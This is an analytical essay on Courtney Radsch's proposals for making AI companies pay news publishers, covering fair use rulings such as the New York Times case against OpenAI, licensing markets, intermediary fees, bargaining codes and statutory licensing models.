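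The Supreme Court gave news reporting more protection in 1918, when it stopped a rival agency from taking the Associated Press's war news and selling it as its own, on grounds of unfair competition. Later courts severely narrowed that protection. The *Times* tried a related claim against OpenAI and Microsoft, but Judge Sidney Stein dismissed it in April 2025 because federal copyright law overrides it. Congress would probably have to create any right to be paid for the cost of finding facts.

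Radsch's other reply, that journalism is "much more than facts", is legally stronger. A reporter chooses the words, structure and analysis of a story, and training copies all of them. OpenAI prefers to cite items such as sports results from July 13, 1941 and Colorado snow totals for one day in 2023. A long investigation has far more protected expression than either, so the second fair use factor should vary from article to article.

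This factor rarely decides a case. The authors lost on training in the two California rulings even though it favoured them. It also favoured ROSS Intelligence, a legal search company, in the 2025 trial-court ruling against ROSS, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

The facts objection weakens the publishers' case more under the fourth factor. In the Google Books case, the court accepted that an author might lose a sale because a snippet supplied a date or historical fact, but held that copyright doesn't protect against this kind of loss. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to news. If a chatbot tells someone in new words how the school board voted, the newspaper may lose a reader, but the court can't count that loss as harm. The publishers therefore need to show that AI products replace their expression, or that the copying harmed another market the law recognises.

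### Whether lost licence fees count

Radsch identifies licensing as that other market. She says the thousands of publishers now using licensing platforms, including a Danish collective that represents 99 percent of the country's publishers, show "very clearly" that a market exists. Unpaid copying deprives publishers of fees in that market, so she argues the fourth factor should count against it.

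The standard reply is that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular. A publisher loses a fee only if the company needed a licence, which is what the court is trying to decide. If lost fees counted as harm, any owner could defeat fair use by offering to sell permission, even to a critic who wanted to quote a few lines.

The Second Circuit has partly resolved this circularity. In 1994 it held that Texaco's scientists needed permission to photocopy journal articles, partly because a workable licensing system existed. In 2006 it allowed a publisher to reproduce Grateful Dead posters in an illustrated history without a licence, because copyright owners can't prevent a transformative use by selling licences for it. So in New York, lost licence fees can count against fair use, but mainly when the use isn't very transformative. Radsch's argument could help a copyright owner whose case is already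 strong on the first factor, but it probably couldn't make up for weakness there.

The deals are decent evidence of a market for retrieval, since many of the platforms charge for each crawl or each use in an answer. They are weaker evidence of a market for training, which is where Radsch most needs evidence.

### How judges have treated market harm

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup rejected the licensing argument, holding that authors had no right to a market for training licences. He compared their fear of competing AI-written books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. He ruled that training was fair use but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. The piracy exposed it to damages, although the settlement is sometimes cited as a price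 for training.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also rejected the lost-fees argument as circular. But he disagreed with Alsup about competition, reasoning that a model can produce so many competing works that it depresses the market for human ones, even if no output copies anyone's sentences. Chhabria called this market dilution and expected it to defeat fair use in many cases. Meta won because the thirteen authors had offered almost no evidence of market dilution. According to PPC Land, the news publishers now quote his suggestion that news may be especially vulnerable to this kind of competition.

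The US Copyright Office had gone further in May 2025. Its report treated both lost licences and market dilution as possible harms, and counted lost licences where a market for them existed or was likely to develop. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some wouldn't, depending on the purpose, the source of the copies and the effect on the market. The Open Markets Institute had contributed to the consultation for the report. In the institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2025), Radsch's colleague Karina Montoya welcomed the report but noted that it doesn't bind courts. Radsch oversimplified the report a year later when she said the office had found it "really isn't fair use to just take everyone's data". She also said that the report came out despite the firing of the office's director, Shira Perlmutter, but President Trump fired Perlmutter after its release.

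The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule on AI training, sided with the rights holder, Thomson Reuters, on September 29, 2026. ROSS had trained its search tool on questions that contractors wrote using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the court called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Its advertisements compared the two services, its prices were similar, and some law firms switched.

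The ruling helps publishers less than the result suggests. ROSS's tool only returned passages from judges' opinions, whereas generative AI companies argue that their use is transformative because their models produce new text. The harm to Westlaw, a rival of ROSS, was also unusually easy to see. Sag (2025) explains in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the trial court had gone further and counted harm to a market for legal AI training data. A publisher citing ROSS against OpenAI would need to show that ChatGPT competes with a newspaper in a similar way.

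Reactions were split. Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the court had misapplied merger, the rule that copyright can't protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. That objection also matters for news, because a simple fact, such as a mayor's resignation, can be reported in only a few ways.

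### The *Times* case

The *New York Times* and OpenAI discussed a licence in 2023 but didn't agree on one. On December 27 the *Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the talks were in good faith, that it learned of the suit by reading the newspaper, and that the *Times* had manipulated its prompts to force the copying. Radsch saw the suit as a sign of how far apart the two sides were on the value of journalism.

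In January 2025 Radsch wrote in a Brookings essay that the parties had argued over whether the court should dismiss the case under fair use. OpenAI discussed fair use in its papers, but it asked Judge Stein to dismiss only parts of the case, including claims over copying more than three years old. His ruling of April 4, 2025 let the main copyright claims proceed, including the older ones, and dismissed some others. It didn't decide fair use, though readers who relied on Radsch's description would have thought it had rejected OpenAI's main defence.

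By 2026 the court had combined the suit with those of other news publishers, including the *Daily News* group, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. On September 4, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where they think the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. OpenAI counts 10.8 million articles in dispute and says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of them in its training data.

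OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns how rarely ChatGPT repeats articles. Its expert searched 20 million conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim copying. When experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis tried to force copying with more than 250 million prompts, they got parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles and, on average, under 4.4 percent of the text of each. OpenAI compares this with the 16 percent that experts extracted from a book in the Google Books case.

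These numbers are good evidence that ChatGPT is a poor way to read old *Times* articles for free. They provide little evidence about readers who get the substance of a story in other words, but copyright law mostly excludes losses from that kind of reading because it doesn't protect facts.

OpenAI's economist Avi Goldfarb compared individual users' behaviour and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI adds that the *Times* has record subscriber numbers, and that two-thirds of the *Times* articles at issue hardly compete with today's news because they appeared before 1981. Kint (2026), writing for a publishers' trade body, replies in *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it* that copying can still harm a growing company. That is true, but Goldfarb's comparison of users is harder to dismiss than the subscriber totals.

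The publishers answer that fair use is a defence, so the companies must prove there was no harm. They also stress that chatbots do the same job as newspapers. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they quote Microsoft's own lead counsel, who had said that chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question" and don't just return links. Microsoft's records also show lower click-through rates to the publishers' sites from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, though the figures are blacked out in the public filing.

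Publishers have stronger evidence of lost clicks against Google, which isn't a party to the case. PPC Land cites a randomised study in which Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent, but that doesn't show how ChatGPT affected traffic to the *Times*.

To support their market dilution argument, the publishers calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. They also name an operation that runs 200 AI-written publications with four employees. This supplies some of the evidence that Chhabria found missing in *Kadrey*, but a low cost of production isn't yet evidence that real newspapers lost sales.

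How the companies obtained the articles may matter too, as it did in *Bartz*. The publishers say OpenAI used a collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles whose licence allowed only non-commercial language research, education and technology development. They divide the companies' conduct into five stages, including acquisition, training and retrieval, so that a win for the companies on one stage wouldn't excuse the others. For now they seek judgment on retrieval and outputs only against Microsoft, because they have also asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that dispute in July. OpenAI won a smaller dispute over evidence in October, when the publishers withdrew a study after it emerged that their lawyers had paid for it.

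OpenAI also argues that publishers gave implied permission for retrieval. It announced its browsing bot in March 2023 and explained how to block it, and the *Times* waited nearly a year to block it. The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, and Radsch argues for consent in almost the same words.

Radsch had warned in May that political pressure would reach the courts. On September 3 the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* says the department argued that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers. OpenAI later promoted 20 supporting briefs. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) notes that OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which supports neither side. Wikimedia thinks that training was probably fair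 use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

Stein had not ruled on fair use as of November 2026. Wikimedia's split looks like a plausible outcome. It would benefit publishers that sell access to current reporting more than those that hope to be paid for their archives.

### Whether every answer is a new infringement

Copyright claims in the United States expire after three years, and much of the disputed training is older than that. On the Capitol Forum call, Radsch suggested a way around this limit. She said a system might commit "another copyright violation" each time it uses the underlying model to produce an answer, because it uses the training data again.

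American law starts a new three-year period for suing with each separate infringement. But a company that uses what it learned from a copy isn't necessarily making another copy. The theory works only if the model contains the article and each answer copies or otherwise infringes it.

European courts disagree about whether AI models store copies of the works they were trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled against the photo agency Getty Images, holding that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's pictures. A week later, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs, since simple prompts reproduced them almost word for word. The court also held that the EU's exception for data mining didn't cover this kind of memorisation. Both were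 first-instance rulings, and Radsch doubts that American judges will pay much attention to Europe.

Even the Munich ruling would give the theory only limited support, because it concerned songs that the model had memorised, while OpenAI's figures suggest that most news articles can't be recovered. The second step is even harder to support. A company can load a model into memory once and use it for many requests, so an unrelated question doesn't obviously make a new copy of a *Times* investigation. An answer that repeats protected passages would be a new infringement, but a publisher could sue over that answer without Radsch's theory.

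The Justice Department's brief takes a similar position. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the department wants courts to assess each use separately and to distinguish internal training from public outputs. The *Times* may also not need the theory, because Stein has already let the newspaper's older claims proceed. The theory would matter more to a publisher that knew about the copying years ago and still hasn't sued.

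### Why Radsch wants more lawsuits

Radsch expects litigation to take years and isn't hopeful that the courts will settle the matter, but still thinks "we need a lot more lawsuits", in many more countries. Radsch's model is the case of Napster, the free music-sharing service that American courts effectively shut down in 2001. In Radsch's account, licensed services grew because the free alternative had become too expensive and legally uncertain.

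A lawsuit can affect licensing negotiations before it is decided, because even a modest chance of owing large damages gives a company a reason to buy licences. The usual minimum for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss, is $750 per work. If all 6.3 million articles that OpenAI concedes are at issue in training counted as separate works, the minimum would be about $4.7 billion. The publishers are therefore asking Stein to count damages by article instead of by newspaper issue.

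Small newspapers can't easily make this threat. They must generally register their work with the Copyright Office before suing over it, and usually before the copying began if they want to claim statutory damages. Few local papers have done this for every story, let alone budgeted for years of expert witnesses. The *Times* case could set a precedent that helps or hurts them.

Napster is an imperfect comparison. Its users exchanged complete songs, so there was no question of whether a new use had transformed them, and the record companies' case was much easier than the publishers' is. The record companies won, but American recorded-music revenue still roughly halved between 1999 and the mid-2010s, and began to recover only as paid streaming spread.

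## Collective bargaining and licensing: how Radsch would have AI firms pay

Most newspapers will never sue an AI company, so any money they get will have to come from a deal or a new law. Radsch thinks most of them can't get individual deals, because there are too many publishers and too few people to negotiate. Radsch told The Capitol Forum in May 2026 that even OpenAI had only a couple of employees making deals with publishers. A local paper usually has nobody who can spend months negotiating a contract.

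Sag, who is on the other side of the debate, sees a similar problem with individual deals. At its normal rate of output, the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. A developer therefore can't fill a training set through deals with a few large publishers, and a small publisher's archive isn't worth the cost of a negotiation. Sag concludes that licensing for training doesn't work, while Radsch concludes that publishers should negotiate as a group or that the law should set the terms.

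### Three tiers and a double bind

In April 2026 Radsch and Karina Montoya published *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a study of the market for licensing content to AI companies. According to the Open Markets Institute, they drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, other creators and licensing startups. These people know the market well, but the startups stand to gain if it grows, and one of them, TollBit, supplied the study's click-through data.

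The study divides the market into three tiers. The most visible tier is private deals between large AI companies and well-known publishers. Price reports that News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth an estimated $250 million over five years and that People Inc., a magazine publisher, gets at least $16 million a year from OpenAI. Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times* about $20 million a year, less than one percent of the newspaper's revenue. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* puts AI companies' commitments to news publishers at $3 billion so far, compared with an estimated $7 trillion for AI infrastructure over the same period.

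The middle tier consists of intermediaries such as TollBit, ProRata and Cloudflare, which let publishers charge for their work without negotiating every contract. The remaining publishers, who are the majority, get nothing. They include most local, ethnic, Indigenous and non-English media, whose loss Radsch thinks would do the most civic harm.

Deals haven't protected publishers' traffic either. In the June 2026 essay for Brookings, Radsch wrote that the roughly sixfold fall in click-through rates during 2025 had "essentially evaporated" the advantage of having a deal. The advantage shrank greatly, but publishers with deals still had almost five times the click-through rate of those without. The deals may not explain that gap, because AI companies mostly sign well-known publishers.

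Radsch calls publishers' position a "double bind". AI products take their readers, which makes publishers more dependent on licensing, and some of the companies behind those products also run the markets where publishers would sell licences. Microsoft fits this description best. Its Copilot chatbot answers questions that might have sent someone to a newspaper, and its Publisher Content Marketplace, which started with eight invited publishers, pays for content that Copilot uses. Google's summaries probably take more readers from publishers than Copilot does, but the big companies' marketplaces that Radsch names belong to Microsoft, Cloudflare and, reportedly, Amazon. Cloudflare has no popular chatbot competing for readers, so the concern is how much it can charge as a middleman.

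In *Adaptive partnerships in the AI data marketplace*, a prediction for 2025, Radsch expected competition among the startups to give publishers "lots of opportunities" to experiment. Radsch now worries that larger companies will buy the startups or scare off their investors. The startups described a more basic problem, which is that content is hard to sell while AI companies can still take it for free.

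### Putting a price on content

Most contracts are secret, so publishers look to the few public prices for guidance. In the 2024 brief, Radsch divides Google's $60 million deal with the discussion site Reddit among 50 million daily users and gets about 83 cents per user per year. Those figures actually give $1.20. Reddit's stock-market filing of February 2024 reported about 73 million daily users, which gives 82 cents, so her result is about right and her user count is probably out of date.

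Pricing by the number of users is a bigger problem, because a newspaper's readers don't write its articles the way Reddit's users write the posts Google is paying for. At 83 cents per reader, a local paper with 20,000 daily readers would earn $16,600 a year, which wouldn't pay for one reporter, however good its coverage was. Radsch says accurate journalism could be worth far more than Reddit posts. That may be true, but we can't work out how much more from the Reddit price.

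Pay-per-crawl markets avoid this problem by letting publishers set a price for each page. What a publisher keeps then depends on the intermediary. Suppose AI companies pay $1,000 to crawl a newspaper's site:

| Intermediary's share | Publisher keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $1,000 | TollBit |
| 30 percent | $700 | Cloudflare, reportedly |
| 50 percent | $500 | ProRata |

Cloudflare wouldn't disclose its share, so Radsch relied on two people with direct knowledge and on its chief executive's remarks in a podcast. ProRata's 50 percent isn't quite comparable, because the company plans to split advertising revenue from its own answer engine.

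Radsch compares a 30 percent share with the fees of Apple's and Google's app stores and sees it as a sign of monopoly. But a share that size doesn't by itself show a monopoly, since ProRata, a startup without one, takes more. A marketplace that charges publishers nothing also has to earn money some other way, and if it charges buyers, they may pay less for the content.

For now, the number of paying customers probably matters more than the fee. At one cent a page, a publisher would need 100,000 paid crawls to earn $1,000. Cloudflare wrote in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that a market for content has emerged, but Digiday reports that unpaid scraping keeps spreading despite publishers' attempts to block it.

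### Bargaining as a group

Publishers would have more power if they negotiated together, but competitors that agree on a price can break antitrust law. Radsch therefore wants an exemption for joint bargaining. A hundred local papers could then hire one negotiator and threaten to withhold all their work at once. Radsch suggests US states could pass such an exemption without waiting for Congress. However, a state can't simply waive federal antitrust law, and would have to supervise the bargaining.

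Unlike an exemption, a news bargaining code obliges an AI company to negotiate, usually with arbitration if the talks fail. Radsch finds Australia's version attractive because it uses final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one figure and the arbitrator has to pick one of them. Suppose a group of publishers asks for $10 million a year, an AI company offers $2 million, and the arbitrator thinks $5 million is fair. The company's offer is closer, so the publishers get $2 million. If they had asked for $7 million, they would have got it. Both sides therefore have a reason to be moderate, whereas an arbitrator who could split the difference would encourage extreme demands.

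The arbitrator still needs some idea of what payment is fair. In written testimony to Oregon's legislature (dated April 2024, though it discusses events of April 2025), Radsch cites economists who estimated that Google owed American publishers more than $10 billion a year. The economists assumed that Google and the publishers would split evenly the extra value they create together. Even if that split is fair, no one has measured the extra value for a chatbot.

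One large advantage of bargaining codes over lawsuits is that they rest on competition policy, so a national legislature could require payment even if judges decided that AI training was fair use.

### What the codes paid

The existing codes were written for search and social media, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but they do show that a code can raise substantial sums. After Australia passed its law in 2021, Google and, to a lesser extent, Meta made deals that Radsch puts at A$220 million a year. The threat of arbitration was enough to secure these deals, as the government didn't designate either company under the code. Most of the money went to big publishers, although the public broadcaster ABC also got a deal and some small publishers negotiated as a group. Meta said in March 2024 that it wouldn't renew its deals, so the annual figure describes the early years.

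Canada tried to spread the money more widely. Google agreed in November 2023 to pay C$100 million a year. The rules limit private broadcasters to 30 percent and the public broadcaster to 7 percent, which leaves most of the money for newspapers and online outlets. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead of paying. Radsch cites an estimate that this removed 11 million views of journalism a day. A local outlet that depended on Facebook for readers could easily have lost more than it gained from Google.

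Whether an AI company could block news, as Meta did in Canada, depends on how it uses news. It can stop its chatbot from fetching articles, but it can't easily remove what the model learned from them in training. Google also tested blocking news in Canada before it agreed to pay, and Radsch thinks it changed course because search is less useful without news. By the same reasoning, publishers would have some leverage over a product that answers questions about current events, but very little over a coding assistant.

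To prevent withdrawals, Radsch recommends a duty to carry news, based partly on the rules for local television and cable. Under those rules, an American station can require a cable company to carry it for free or negotiate for payment and risk being dropped, but it can't compel both carriage and payment. Oregon's legislature also had constitutional concerns about a duty to carry news. In December 2024, Australia instead proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by paying publishers, so that dropping news would no longer save them money.

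The United States has no comparable law. The federal Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have combined an antitrust exemption with final-offer arbitration. A Senate committee approved versions of it in 2022 and 2023, but neither got a vote in the full Senate. Oregon's SB 686 covered crawling and scraping, so it might have applied to AI companies, but it did not pass in the 2025 session. Radsch says Google spent more than $10 million in one quarter of 2024 to defeat a similar bill in California.

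### Collective and statutory licences

Under collective licensing, an organisation sells one licence covering all its members' work and divides the income among them. Copyright organisations in the United States, Australia and Germany already offer some collective licences for AI. A law can extend such a licence to similar publishers that haven't joined, unless they object. Radsch and Montoya want governments to explore this option, which would help small papers that don't know the organisation exists.

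A statutory licence goes further, because a public body normally sets the price. Radsch's model is music, where musicians don't have to find every radio station that plays their songs or everyone who performs a cover. In the United States, anyone can record a cover of a released song under a statutory licence, but radio stations mostly pay songwriters through collective organisations and pay performers nothing for playing recordings over the air. A legislature that wanted to copy the music model would have to choose which of these arrangements to follow.

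Dividing the money would be harder than in music. A radio station can list the songs it played, and an AI company can log the articles its system fetched, but a model's answer doesn't come with a list of the training articles that influenced it. Radsch hopes that attribution technology will solve this, and points to startups that have built some. Complete Music Update (2025) adds that it would be difficult to share the money among millions of creators in different industries. Simple rules would also have side effects, since paying per article would reward the sites that publish the most, and paying per retrieval would favour celebrity news over reporting on county budgets.

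The 2024 brief also suggests taxing generative AI companies to finance a fund that rights holders could apply to. A fund doesn't require proof of copying, and it could support reporting that AI systems rarely use. But it depends on politicians to maintain its funding. In 2024 California dropped its bargaining bill in exchange for a fund that Google and the state would finance, and the next year the governor cut the state's first contribution from $30 million to $10 million.

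### The European Parliament study

Radsch's main academic support for statutory licensing is *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament by the economist Christian Peukert (2025). Peukert compared a statutory licence with three alternatives: a free exception to copyright, a free exception with an opt-out, and a market in which AI companies need permission. The statutory licence came out best under most assumptions. The exception with an opt-out, which is roughly what the EU has now, came out worst.

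The study isn't Parliament's official position. Parliament adopted a separate report on March 10, 2026, which also moved towards payment and transparency, though less decisively than Open Future wanted in *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026).

Peukert's model assumes that AI is worth more when it can use more existing work and when new work replaces what has gone out of date:

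A = θ(σ) × D × μ^m

Here A is how much users value AI, D is the stock of existing work, and θ(σ) reflects how much of that stock AI companies can use. The term μ is new work as a share of what is needed to keep the stock fresh, capped at 1, and m is how much freshness matters. If creators produce only 80 percent of the new work needed, the value of AI falls by 20 percent when m is 1 and by about 2 percent when m is 0.1. If m is zero, paying for new work would raise prices without making AI better.

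The argument for payment therefore depends heavily on m, the importance of fresh data, which Peukert says still needs better evidence. Fresh data probably matters a lot for news and little for mathematics.

The evidence that creators produce less because of AI is also narrow. It comes from four studies of image platforms, which found that contributions fell by about 20 percent after AI-related changes, such as Unsplash releasing its photos for commercial AI use. People who give photos away may react very differently from a newspaper with salaried reporters.

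Two of Peukert's conclusions also fit poorly with Radsch's view of payment as largely a debt that very rich companies owe. Peukert thinks payment should encourage future work, not compensate owners for past use as an end in itself. The study also finds that users would bear most of the cost through higher prices, so the best royalty is about the lowest one that keeps enough new work coming.

### A licence publishers can leave

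Radsch cites Peukert's study in support of statutory licensing, but the study's ranking doesn't automatically apply to the version Radsch prefers, which lets owners opt out. Peukert's licence is compulsory, and it ranks so well partly because AI companies would have access to nearly everything. In the model, losing some of the material can reduce the value of AI more than proportionally. For example, if that value is proportional to the square of the share available, it falls by 19 percent when the owners of a tenth of the material opt out, because 0.9 squared is 0.81.

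An opt-out would also change which publishers stay. The *New York Times* could probably earn more from its own deals than from a standard rate, so it would have good reason to leave. A weekly paper would stay because it has no alternative. If the rate reflected the value of the whole collection, each major publisher that left would reduce what the others received. The result might resemble today's market, except that small publishers would at least get something.

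A compulsory licence would avoid this problem by removing the right to refuse, which is central to Radsch's case for opt-in. PYMNTS notes that many artists object to AI training whether or not they get paid, and that music owners under statutory licences complain that they get less than full market value. Radsch's position, that explicit consent is necessary where no statute exists, works well for a newspaper that mainly wants income, but less well for a writer who doesn't want AI companies to use the work at any price. An opt-out would protect that writer only if the writer knew about it and acted, which is the burden Radsch objects to in existing opt-outs.

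A legislature could reduce the conflict by setting a collective rate for training, where each work adds little and tracking is hard, and requiring permission for retrieval, where a publisher can control access page by page.

### Whether licensing would protect the biggest AI companies

Making AI companies pay could also entrench the ones that can afford it. The copyright scholar Kristelia García argues that expensive exclusive deals create "data moats", because a startup can't pay News Corp $250 million as OpenAI can. Peukert agrees in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) and adds that private deals would concentrate publishing too, since only the largest content owners can negotiate them.

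Radsch accepts that this is a danger, and proposes lighter rules for AI companies below a certain size and a ban on exclusive deals, at least for the biggest platforms. García would allow exclusivity for about six months, after which any AI company could license the same material at a statutory rate. García would make that rate unattractive so that publishers and AI companies would prefer to negotiate non-exclusive deals. Peukert would give every AI company the same blanket licence, with larger companies paying more.

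García's plan takes effect only when there is an exclusive deal. Reddit has deals with both Google and OpenAI, and Radsch says big companies are gaining control of this market without formal exclusivity. The plan also doesn't help a local paper that has never received an offer.

Under Peukert's blanket licence, the local paper would get paid and the startup would get access. If the fee were a percentage of revenue, Radsch's size thresholds would also be mostly unnecessary. At 2 percent, a startup with $1 million in sales would pay $20,000, while a company with $10 billion would pay $200 million. An exemption below a threshold would let small companies use the work for free and give them a reason to stay just under it. The drawback of a percentage fee is that a startup that used a lot of journalism before it had any sales would pay publishers almost nothing.
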